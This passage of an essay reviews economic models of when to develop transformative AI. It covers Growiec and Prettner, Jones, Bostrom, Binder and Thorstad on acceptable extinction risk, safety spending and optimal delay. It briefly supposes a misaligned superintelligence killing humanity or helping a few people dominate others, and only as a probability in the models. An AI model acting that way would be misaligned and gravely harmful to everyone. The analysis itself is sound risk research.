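They try values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the curvature θ, discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, and growth after AI from 5% to 40% a year. Without an AI takeover, growth is 1.75%. The table uses a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after AI. In the table, a is the growth rate after AI, p is the chance of immediate extinction, q is the chance that an AI with good goals turns lethal after 50 years, and M(t) is the chance that humanity is still alive after t years.

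| Scenario | Expected welfare | Acceptable if θ = 1 | Acceptable if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | W₀ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C₀e^(gt)) dt | | |
| Cornucopia | W₁ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C₀e^(at)) dt | always | always |
| Certain extinction after T years | W₂ = ∫₀^T e^(−ρt) u(C₀e^(at)) dt | T of at least 42 | T of at least 196 |
| Possible extinction at once | (1 − p) × W₁ | p up to 45% | p up to 0.28% |
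| The same, with possible extinction after 50 years (p = 0.003%) | (1 − p) × [q × W₂ + (1 − q) × W₁] | any q | q up to 1.2% |
| Yearly danger that rises with consumption, up to a ceiling | ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) M(t) u(C₀e^(at)) dt | ceiling up to 1.7% | ceiling up to 0.009% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as the realistic curvature, and at that value their planner rejects transformative AI unless it is almost perfectly safe. If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, without a ceiling, the planner rejects AI unless that effect is too small for their computer to distinguish from zero. With a curvature of 2, the planner already finds an immediate risk of 0.003% too high, so it accepts no further risk of a delayed catastrophe.

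The planner can also refuse AI when ordinary growth already produces infinite welfare, as it does with a curvature of 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%. Any certain date of extinction is then unacceptable, even one a billion years away. But with the same curvature and a discount rate of 3%, 30% growth makes cornucopia infinitely good while welfare under ordinary growth remains finite, so the planner would accept any one-off risk of extinction below 100%. These results are probably better evidence against using low curvature over an infinite future than evidence about AI.

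### Why their limits are so much lower than Jones's

With a utility curvature of 2, Jones calculates that an extinction risk of about 5% is acceptable in return for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner calculate an acceptable risk of about 0.001%. Most of this gap comes from how they set the value of being alive.

Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with American estimates. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would make sense if subsistence were one dollar a year. People are then so close to the ceiling on utility that further growth would add almost nothing. If the utility function has a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Hardly anyone behaves as if life were worth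 that much, since people accept the risk of a fatal crash when they drive to work for an ordinary wage.

Setting subsistence high enough to make a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, would raise the acceptable one-off risk in their main example from 0.28% to about 16%. We can therefore learn little from their 0.28% limit about how much danger people ought to accept, though the broader finding that curvature matters enormously still holds.

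Growiec and Prettner also leave out the benefit that changed Jones's limits most, a reduction in ordinary deaths. They consider whether AI might reduce other dangers, but they compare it only with other threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and pandemics, which they judge to be far smaller. Ordinary deaths are much more common. If AI cut each person's yearly chance of dying by half a percentage point, and the discount rate fell from 3% to 2.5% as a result, the acceptable risk in their example would rise from 0.28% to about 17%, even with their extreme value of life.

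Growiec and Prettner are more persuasive about who decides. A planner acting for humanity would be about as cautious as the average person, but the decision may fall to a few company heads and political leaders. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble, and that competition may push them to take even more risk. This could matter a lot, because in Jones's model lowering the curvature of utility from 2 to 1 multiplies the tolerated risk several times.

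Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to make a risky AI safe. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner would permanently give up 87.5% of annual consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure is the value of complete safety. Deciding how much to spend also requires an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

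### Spending on safety instead of waiting

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it less dangerous. Delaying AI is an alternative way to make it safer. Spending reduces consumption now, while delay leaves consumption at its ordinary level but postpones AI's benefits.

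The paper begins by noting that the United States cut economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

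To allow for money that works less well, Jones derives a rule for the share of income, s, that people should spend:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending. Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180 years, the right side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of income.

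His full model assumes a baseline extinction risk of 1% within ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The utility function has a curvature of 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

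Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. His headline result is that the best share was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Giving a modest weight to future generations raised the average share to 18.4%.

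These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. In the baseline, he calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version appears to count the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one. If all ten years of spending are counted, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The best share to spend each year is then zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk.

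That weakens the headline result for anyone who puts the risk near 1%, but people who think AI is more dangerous still have a case for large spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. One percent of American GDP is about $270 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Current spending is surely higher, but it would have to be thousands of times the 2020 figure to reach Jones's 1%.

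The argument doesn't depend on giving enormous weight to future people. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones's two papers together allow a rough comparison between spending to reduce the risk and delaying AI. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, curvature is 2, and successful AI would bring 10% growth and halve mortality. Spending 15.8% of GDP for a decade lowers the risk from 10% to 6.7%, but reduces people's welfare by about as much as losing two years' consumption. In the richer model, delaying AI by one year reduces welfare by about the same amount, mainly because of the deaths that AI would have prevented. Delay is therefore better than spending only if one year of waiting cuts the risk by more than about a third.

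That would be much faster progress than the 10% a year in the earlier examples. But the comparison depends on an invented figure for what money can achieve, and spending looks less favorable if safety research is short of experienced people or needs experiments that take years. Even a budget large enough to run many trials at once can't make a two-year trial finish in a month. Some dangers may also become visible only in systems that nobody has built yet, in which case neither money nor waiting beforehand would help much.

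People could also delay AI and fund safety research at the same time. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research, since AI companies don't bear all of the risk they create. Such a tax would also make AI development more expensive and probably slower.

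## Delay that buys safety when all future people count: Bostrom 2003 and Binder 2021

Jones's main calculations discount later welfare so heavily that the distant future hardly matters. Under the total view with no discount rate, the length of the future matters a great deal. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, and those people don't exist in any year before humanity settles space.

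To estimate this loss, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second. For readers who would rather not count simulated people, he also considers 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star. Each second of delay then still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

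Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though, on these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would add more lives than almost any charity could save. His reason is that an existential catastrophe, which he defines as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential, would be a greater loss than delay. He calculates that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

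Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by expanding into space late. According to a later reference entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase to mean the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly. On Bostrom's own argument, that loss is larger than the loss from delay.

### Exchanging years for safety

The exchange rate follows from the length of the future. Let P be the probability that humanity reaches this future, g its welfare per year and T the number of years it lasts. Its expected value is P × g × T. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.01 × g × T, while each year of delay subtracts P × g. The extra percentage point therefore pays for a delay of about:

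0.01 × T / P years

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and P is close to 1, one percentage point of added safety justifies a delay of up to ten million years. If P is only 50%, it justifies up to about twenty million, because each year of delay then reduces expected value by less.

The welfare flow g has cancelled out because it scales the loss from delay and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. The exchange rate therefore depends on how long the future lasts, not on the enormous number of lives lost per second of delay. According to Ord, a typical species survives for about a million years, and humanity has already existed for 300,000. Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years, and descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer. The table assumes that P is close to 1.

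| Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Fall in risk that justifies one year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 700,000 years (the rest of a typical species' lifespan) | 7,000 years | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1 billion years (Earth stays habitable) | 10 million years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 trillion years (settlement of other stars) | 10 billion years | 1 in 1 trillion |

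The last row overstates how much delay is worthwhile if most of the value lies in distant galaxies, because the expansion of space carries some of them out of reach every year. Ord (2020) estimates the relative loss in *The precipice* at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about 50 million years of delay.

All this assumes that later welfare counts as much as present welfare. Bostrom says that some discounting would leave his conclusion unchanged, but an ordinary discount rate would change it. At 1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay, however long the future lasts.

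### What remains of the sign rule

Under the sign rule, a vastly better world after AI would be an excellent reason to hurry. But if the present flow and the flow after a catastrophe are negligible compared with g, the two-period model's condition for another year of delay reduces to:

s > (1 − p) / (H − t)

With a 20% catastrophe probability and a billion years remaining, a one-year delay has to lower that probability by only 0.8 in a billion to be worthwhile. A fifty-year delay has to lower it by about 4 in 100 million. Making the good outcome even better hardly strengthens the case for speed. In the earlier example with 1,000 years remaining, the required reduction was 0.06 percentage points per year of delay when g was 5, and it never exceeds 0.08 however large g becomes.

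The same arithmetic is a strong argument against a delay that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a pause raised the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by one in a million, and that dictatorship destroyed nearly all future value, the harm would equal a thousand years of delay. So on the total view, the best timing depends almost entirely on whether waiting raises or lowers the total risk, and Bostrom shortens the utilitarian's instruction to "Minimize existential risk!"

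### What stops the delay from being endless

The exchange rate gives the longest delay that a safety improvement would justify, but the improvement may take much less time, so it doesn't follow that humanity should wait for millions of years. Suppose the catastrophe probability starts at 20% and falls continuously at 10% a year, while nothing else threatens humanity. The only loss from waiting is then one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. After about 184 years, the remaining risk is 2 in a billion, and delaying another year for safety work would lose more than it gained.

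Background risk makes the delay much shorter. In Binder's model, humanity can at any time build a superintelligence (the model's version of transformative AI). If the system is aligned, humanity reaches a "win-state" in which it achieves its full potential. If not, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximize the chance of the win-state.

Let k be humanity's background risk of extinction per year, and let the AI risk p start at p₀ and fall at the rate s. If humanity launches after t years, the probability of reaching the win-state is:

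e^(−kt) × (1 − p), where p = p₀ × e^(−st)

The first factor is the probability of surviving the wait, and the second is the probability that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer lowers the AI risk at the rate s × p. But it also exposes humanity to extinction at the rate k, which would forfeit a launch with a 1 − p chance of success. The best time to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal:

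s × p = k × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = k / (k + s)

With Binder's illustrative rates of 0.1% for k and 10% for s, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. At that level, another year of safety work would remove a tenth of the remaining 1%, or 0.1 percentage points, which is about equal to the background risk humanity would face during that year.

The starting risk affects how long humanity should wait, but not the risk it should accept at launch. Reaching the threshold takes 30 years if the risk starts at 20% and 45 years if it starts at 90%. In the 20% case, launching immediately gives an 80% chance of the win-state, and launching after 30 years gives 96%. Waiting 100 years lowers the chance to 90%, and waiting 1,000 lowers it to 37%, almost entirely because humanity may die out first.

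In a note to his 2026 paper, Bostrom summarises Binder's optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is correct if "safety" means the probability that the launch succeeds. Someone who instead compared the 10% yearly fall in AI risk with the 0.1% background risk would never launch.

Binder also shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the AI remains, provided it has some chance of success. Permanent waiting would end in extinction anyway. The best wait also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the pace of safety research:

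t* ≤ −ln(1 − p₀) / k

Beyond this date, humanity is less likely to survive the wait than to launch AI successfully today, so waiting isn't justified even if it would make the AI perfectly safe. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the limit is 223 years for an AI that starts with a 20% risk and about 2,300 years for one that starts with a 90% risk.

### Who faces which background risk

The launch threshold is sensitive to k. The following table keeps the starting AI risk at 20% and safety progress at 10% a year.

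| Background risk per year | AI risk to accept at launch | Best delay | Chance of the win-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 7.9 years | 84.0% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 1.8 years | 80.3% |
| 2.5% or more | 20% (launch at once) | none | 80.0% |

*Differential technological development* describes an earlier calculation based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. On a simple reading of their answers, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total risk of the most extreme catastrophes.

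Binder points out that most governments and companies care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals and descendants, than about humanity's. A government can fall in a war that humanity survives, so the government's yearly risk is higher than the risk of human extinction. If it puts its own risk at 1% a year, it will launch at an AI risk of about 9%, while a planner acting for humanity would wait until the risk was 1%. (Individuals also face a much higher yearly chance of death than humanity does, and the same threshold reappears as a limiting case in Bostrom's calculations for people alive today.)

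Binder worries that this could make safety research backfire. If someone publishes a technique that lowers AI risk from 12% to 8%, the selfish government will launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait.

But this doesn't show that publishing the technique does harm. Without it, the government would have waited about three years for ordinary safety progress and then launched at 9% risk, which is worse than launching now at 8%. Publishing does harm only if a treaty, a change of government or some other event in those three years would have prevented the reckless launch. Binder's concern is therefore more serious when negotiations are making progress than when nobody is trying to restrain the government.

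### Changing the assumptions

The 1% threshold assumes that safety research can remove all of the danger if it has enough time. Suppose instead that 5 percentage points of the original 20% risk can never be removed, while the other 15 shrink by 10% a year. The best delay is still about 28 years, but the risk at launch is now nearly 6%. Irreducible danger raises the risk at launch but hardly changes the best date, because waiting can't remove it.

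Progress may also be uneven. If AI risk stays at 5% for ten years and a breakthrough then cuts it to 1%, waiting for the breakthrough gives a 98% chance of the win-state, compared with 95% for launching immediately. Someone who looked only at the next year would see no progress and launch. Binder acknowledges that the stopping rule is only local, and Houlden's code went wrong in the same way.

The background risk may also change. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. If the annual background risk jumped from 0.1% to 1% after twenty years, the best plan in the example would be to launch then, with an AI risk of 2.7%, instead of waiting another ten years. If the background risk fell towards zero, humanity could wait longer.

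Binder treats every win-state as equally good, but waiting might change what people do with a successful AI. If each year of delay raised the value of the win-state by more than 0.1%, waiting would be worthwhile even for an AI that was already perfectly safe, because the improvement would outweigh the background risk. If delay lowered the value by 0.1% a year, perhaps because the likely winners of the race were becoming less democratic, that would have the same effect as doubling the background risk. Humanity should then launch after 23 years, at an AI risk of about 2%. These changes in value are tiny compared with the differences between surviving futures that MacAskill has in mind, so an error about the direction of political change could easily matter more than an error about k.

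The best launch date depends less on how bad the bad outcome is. Binder leaves out futures full of suffering, though he notes that they would be straightforward to add. If an AI catastrophe were as bad as the win-state is good, humanity should launch after 37 years, once the risk has fallen to 0.5% instead of 1%. If AI successors produced half the value of the win-state, as Barnett might argue, the threshold would be 2% and the best delay would be 23 years.

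### Whether the future will be long enough

Binder's model assumes that the win-state is permanently safe, and the exchange rate of ten million years also depends on a future that lasts. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper *High risk, low reward* is the subject of Harris's *Summary*, doubts that we can count on such a future. He argues that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important only if humanity is passing through a "time of perils" that will give way to a very safe period. If the danger stays high, the future is probably short, so reducing the risk now protects less.

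Suppose every century after AI carries a 20% risk of extinction. A civilisation that survives the launch can then expect to last about five centuries, so lowering the launch risk by one percentage point adds only five years to its expected future. The same reduction adds a hundred years if the later risk is 1% a century, and 100,000 years if it is one in 100,000. Thorstad draws the surprising conclusion that the case for reducing existential risk gets stronger as the risk gets lower.

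Binder assumes that successful AI would end the dangerous period, and it is one of the few things that might plausibly do so. Thorstad challenges people who make this assumption to explain why it would. An aligned superintelligence might prevent wars and stop engineered pandemics, but people could also use it to invent new weapons, and nobody has shown that the yearly risk would then stay near zero for millions of years.

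Doubts about space travel are less damaging, because the number of reachable stars affects the number of lives, and the number of lives cancels out of the exchange rate between delay and risk. If civilisation never left Earth but survived there for a billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify ten million years of delay.

Someone who thinks a very long future is unlikely can still include it in the expected value. If humanity's future has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, its expected length is at least ten million years, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify about 100,000 years of delay.

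### Relying on tiny probabilities

Many people distrust this last step because it bases the decision on a future that the decision-maker gives only a 1% chance. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough future would override everything else. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value has to accept this or explain at what point small probabilities stop counting.

The case for delaying AI doesn't need anything so extreme. The earlier example favoured a delay of 31 years with only 1,000 years remaining and probabilities of several percentage points. That result depends on the assumed 10% rate of safety progress. A vast future is needed only to justify a long delay that makes AI very slightly safer.

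In that case, nobody is likely to know whether a pause lowers the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research underground or towards less scrupulous developers. Suppose a pause lowers the risk by one percentage point through better research, but has a 5% chance of handing AI to developers whose systems would raise the risk by 30 points. That chance adds 1.5 points of expected risk, so the pause raises the total risk. If the future were a thousand times longer, the expected loss from this pause would be a thousand times larger.

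### Counting only people who already exist

On the person-affecting view, failing to create future people is not a loss. Bostrom considers a version that counts both existing people and those who will come to exist, but argues that in practice it gives almost no weight to future people. Any choice with a significant effect on the future changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people will be born, and the choice will make hardly any future individuals better or worse off.

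On this view, human extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling space, they would each lose about 40 years of life on average. Bostrom considers that a disaster roughly on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

But he doesn't think anyone can be confident that people alive today will miss out. Technological forecasts fail so often that he thinks it would be unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in medicine or AI below about 1%. Even a 1% chance could have enormous expected value for the living if success meant billions of years of life with greatly expanded abilities. That depends on how quickly each addition of life or resources becomes worth less than the last. He grants that Bill Gates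 doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but doubts that the value of longer life and greater mental capacities would diminish so fast.

The person-affecting utilitarian therefore also has an astronomical benefit to protect, but humanity's survival isn't enough, because people who die before the benefit arrives get nothing from it. Speed therefore matters much more than it does on the total view, where it has almost no value, and the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. About 0.8% of the people now alive die each year. If successful AI would have saved them all, and each of them loses as much as each victim of a catastrophe would, removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of up to about 15 months.

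## The best launch date for people alive today: Bostrom 2026

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, but the paper didn't calculate how long they should wait. His 2026 paper does, counting only the interests of people who already exist and measuring them mainly in years of life.

Bostrom also limits himself to what he calls mundane considerations, those that most educated people wouldn't find outlandish once they accepted that the technology could exist. This excludes aliens, the simulation hypothesis, and digital minds with moral status, so Barnett's contented machines and Metzinger's suffering ones don't affect the result. He had planned to analyse the best timing for all future generations too, but put that off to keep the paper from growing even longer, and says he may never do it.

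Bostrom compares AI with heart surgery. A patient deciding when to have the operation would weigh the danger of waiting against the hope of a more skilful surgeon. They would also consider how much better they would feel afterwards and how much they care about distant years. Bostrom adds these last two factors to his model one at a time.

### Launching now or never launching

Bostrom gets his average of 40 remaining years without superintelligence by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. Someone who always faced this risk would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

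If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The calculation is the same as for the break-even risk in the two-period model, with years of life in place of welfare per year.

The acceptable risk is so high because AI is assumed to end ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The quality of life after AI would then matter a great deal. The acceptable risk would rise to 67% if life after AI were twice as good as life now, and to 93% if it were ten times as good. With 1,400 years to live, making life ten times as good raises the acceptable risk only from 97.1% to 99.7%.

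These limits apply to the chance that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance that it is misaligned. Bostrom thinks people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Provided the survivors have lives worth living, the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%.

### Deriving the launch date

If waiting makes AI safer, the question is how long to wait. Bostrom's appendices answer it with three quantities:

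- A = q₀/(m₀ + ρ), the value of a person's remaining life if AI never arrives
- C = q₁/(m₁ + ρ), the value of a person's remaining life after a successful launch
- B = m₀ + ρ, the rate at which a person's prospect of benefiting from AI loses value while they wait

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after AI, q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it, and ρ is the discount rate. Dividing 1 by the yearly chance of death gives the average length of life, so a chance of 0.025 gives 40 years. Discounting affects the total in the same way as an additional yearly chance of death, so the formula adds ρ to m.

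The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls to p = p₀ × e^(−rt) after t years. A fall of 20% a year corresponds to r = −ln(0.8), or 0.223. The expected value of launching after t years is then:

V(t) = A × (1 − e^(−Bt)) + e^(−Bt) × (1 − p) × C

The first term is the value of life before the launch. The second is the value of the launch, reduced by discounting and by the chance of dying before it happens.

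Waiting a little longer has two benefits. People enjoy their present lives in the meantime, which is worth A × B per year, and the launch becomes safer, which is worth r × p × C. But their prospect of a successful launch also loses value at the rate B × (1 − p) × C. The best moment to launch is when the gains and the loss are equal, and solving for p gives:

p* = B(C − A) / [C(B + r)]

People should launch once the risk has fallen to p*. If it starts above that level, the wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years.

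The term C − A compares life after successful AI with life in the status quo. If it is negative, no risk is low enough and people should never launch. If it is positive and safety keeps improving, they should launch eventually, but the sign doesn't tell them when. Writing the threshold as a product makes this clearer:

p* = (1 − A/C) × B/(B + r)

The first factor is the break-even risk. The second lowers the threshold below break-even when waiting improves safety, and the faster safety improves, the lower the threshold. If r is zero, the second factor is 1, and comparing the present world with the world after AI is enough to decide whether to launch today.

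Because of the second factor, even a wonderful outcome doesn't justify every gamble. As C grows, the first factor approaches 1, but p* never rises above B/(B + r). This limit has the same form as Binder's launch threshold, but uses a person's mortality and discount rate instead of humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

### When a better world is worth waiting for

Suppose life after AI is twice as good as life now, people discount later years at 3%, and the catastrophe probability falls by 20% a year. With Bostrom's death rates, A is 1/0.055 = 18.2, B is 0.055, and C is 2/0.0307 = 65.1. The break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/65.1, or about 72%. Multiplying it by 0.055/0.278 gives a launch threshold of about 14%.

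The table shows the expected value of each choice, in discounted years of life at today's quality.

| Risk today | Launch now | Never launch | Best delay | Launch after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.6 | 18.2 | none | 58.6 |
| 20% | 52.1 | 18.2 | 1.5 years | 52.8 |
| 40% | 39.1 | 18.2 | 4.6 years | 47.4 |
| 60% | 26.0 | 18.2 | 6.4 years | 44.6 |
| 80% | 13.0 | 18.2 | 7.7 years | 42.8 |

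When the risk is between 14% and 72%, launching immediately is better than never launching, but waiting is better still. At a risk of 40%, an immediate launch more than doubles the expected value of a person's remaining life, so someone using the sign rule would launch immediately, but waiting 4.6 years would raise the value by another fifth. Above 72%, launching today is worse than never launching, but the best choice is still to launch within a decade.

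Getting the date slightly wrong can make little difference to expected value. At a starting risk of 20%, the best delay raises expected value by only about 1%, well within the uncertainty of the inputs. Making the good outcome better doesn't change the best date much. If C doubled to 130, the launch threshold would rise only from 14% to 17%, and even an infinitely good outcome couldn't raise it above 20%.

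The model gives a catastrophe a value of zero. Some critics objected that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by helping a few of them dominate everyone else forever. If a catastrophe were as bad as success is good, the threshold would halve to about 7%. At 20% safety progress a year, that adds about three years to the wait. As in the earlier examples of futures full of suffering, the change is much smaller than one might expect for such a terrible outcome.

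### What moves the date

In Bostrom's model, an early launch is best when safety improves either very slowly or very quickly. With a starting risk of 80%, no discounting and life no better after AI than before it, people should launch immediately if safety improves by 0.1% a year, because waiting gains them almost nothing. They should wait 14.3 years at 1% a year and 13.8 years at 10%. At 90% a year, they should wait less than two years, because most of the danger has gone by then.

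The next table gives the best launch delays in Bostrom's model when safety progress is 10% a year. In every row, launching immediately is best if the starting risk is 5% or lower.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life after AI equally good | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting, equally good | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
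| 3% discounting, twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discounting, ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% discounting, twice as good, curvature 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting reduces the value of the extra centuries of life, which makes it less worthwhile to risk an early launch. But it also makes people less willing to postpone a better life. If AI makes life longer but no better, the first effect is stronger. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% then lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

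Bostrom attributes this reversal to how much quality of life improves, but his tables show that the speed of safety progress matters too. If safety improves by only 1% a year and the starting risk is 80%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 21.9 to 31.4 years, even though life after AI is still twice as good.

Some of the longest delays make little sense for a model about people alive today. With a starting risk of 80%, safety progress of 0.1% a year, a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, the best delay is 612 years. The model assumes a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would leave about 1,900 of today's 8.2 billion people alive by then. In reality they would all be dead, so a 612-year delay amounts to never launching.

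The last row of the table adds curvature, but over years of life, whereas Jones applied it to consumption. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, as Bostrom points out, so an extra year is probably worth less to someone who already expects many. He represents this with:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the total number of discounted, quality-adjusted years a person gets, and γ is the curvature. Studies in health economics typically support values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26 for the main results. This curvature lowers the break-even risk in the 72% example to about 61%.

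A curvature of 0.26 makes people only mildly cautious. Someone with this utility function would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, but would accept if winning multiplied it by 2.6. A person with 40 years left would therefore accept a bet with equal chances of immediate death and another 104 years of life. Many people would surely refuse that bet. The estimates may suit choices between ordinary medical treatments, but applying them to a choice between death and 1,400 years of life is a large extrapolation.

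Even with this curvature, people alive today should accept a much higher risk at launch than a planner acting for all future generations would. If the starting risk is 50% or more and safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates that they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%. Binder's planner, with the same rate of safety progress and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, would wait until it had fallen to 1%.

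### Why old, ill and poor people should prefer earlier dates

All these results use an average person, but the best launch date depends on how long someone expects to live. Suppose the starting risk is 20%, safety improves by 20% a year, and there is no discounting or change in quality. Someone who expects to live for another 10 years has a launch threshold of 31%, so they should want AI immediately. Someone with 40 years left should wait about three years, and someone with 60 years left about five.

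A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects successful AI to bring. Another year of waiting therefore adds almost no danger for them, and if they care only about how long they live, they should wait until AI is nearly safe or until they begin to age. But an 80-year-old may not live to see the launch if it takes that long.

The best launch date is earlier for people in poverty because their lives are hard, so they have less to lose and more to gain. With 3% discounting, safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, a comfortable person whose life would become twice as good should wait 6.7 years, while someone whose life would become ten times as good should wait only 4.1 years. Bostrom notes that, on average, people in poor countries also have fewer years left, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is so much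 lower. This too favors an earlier launch.

He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the sick and the poor tend to benefit from an earlier launch, giving their interests more weight brings the best date forward. This is separate from the effect of diminishing returns to years of life. With money, for example, diminishing returns mean that a poor person may get more from $100 than a rich person does. A prioritarian would add that the poor person has a stronger claim to the $100 even if both would benefit equally.

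The effect of age depends on how we measure who is worse off. Old people are worse off if we count the years they have left, but better off if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated. Only one dose is available, and it would let whoever gets it live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. If we count total lifespan, their claims are equal. In rich countries, this measure also tends to favour an earlier launch, because younger people can expect decades of further medical progress to give them longer lives than most of today's older people.

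On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This would make the best date significantly later, since it reduces the value of a 1,400-year life and puts most of the danger on young people, who could lose the years that the old have already had. He thinks the view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a person's thousandth year would be worth as much as their thirtieth.

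People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom therefore expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

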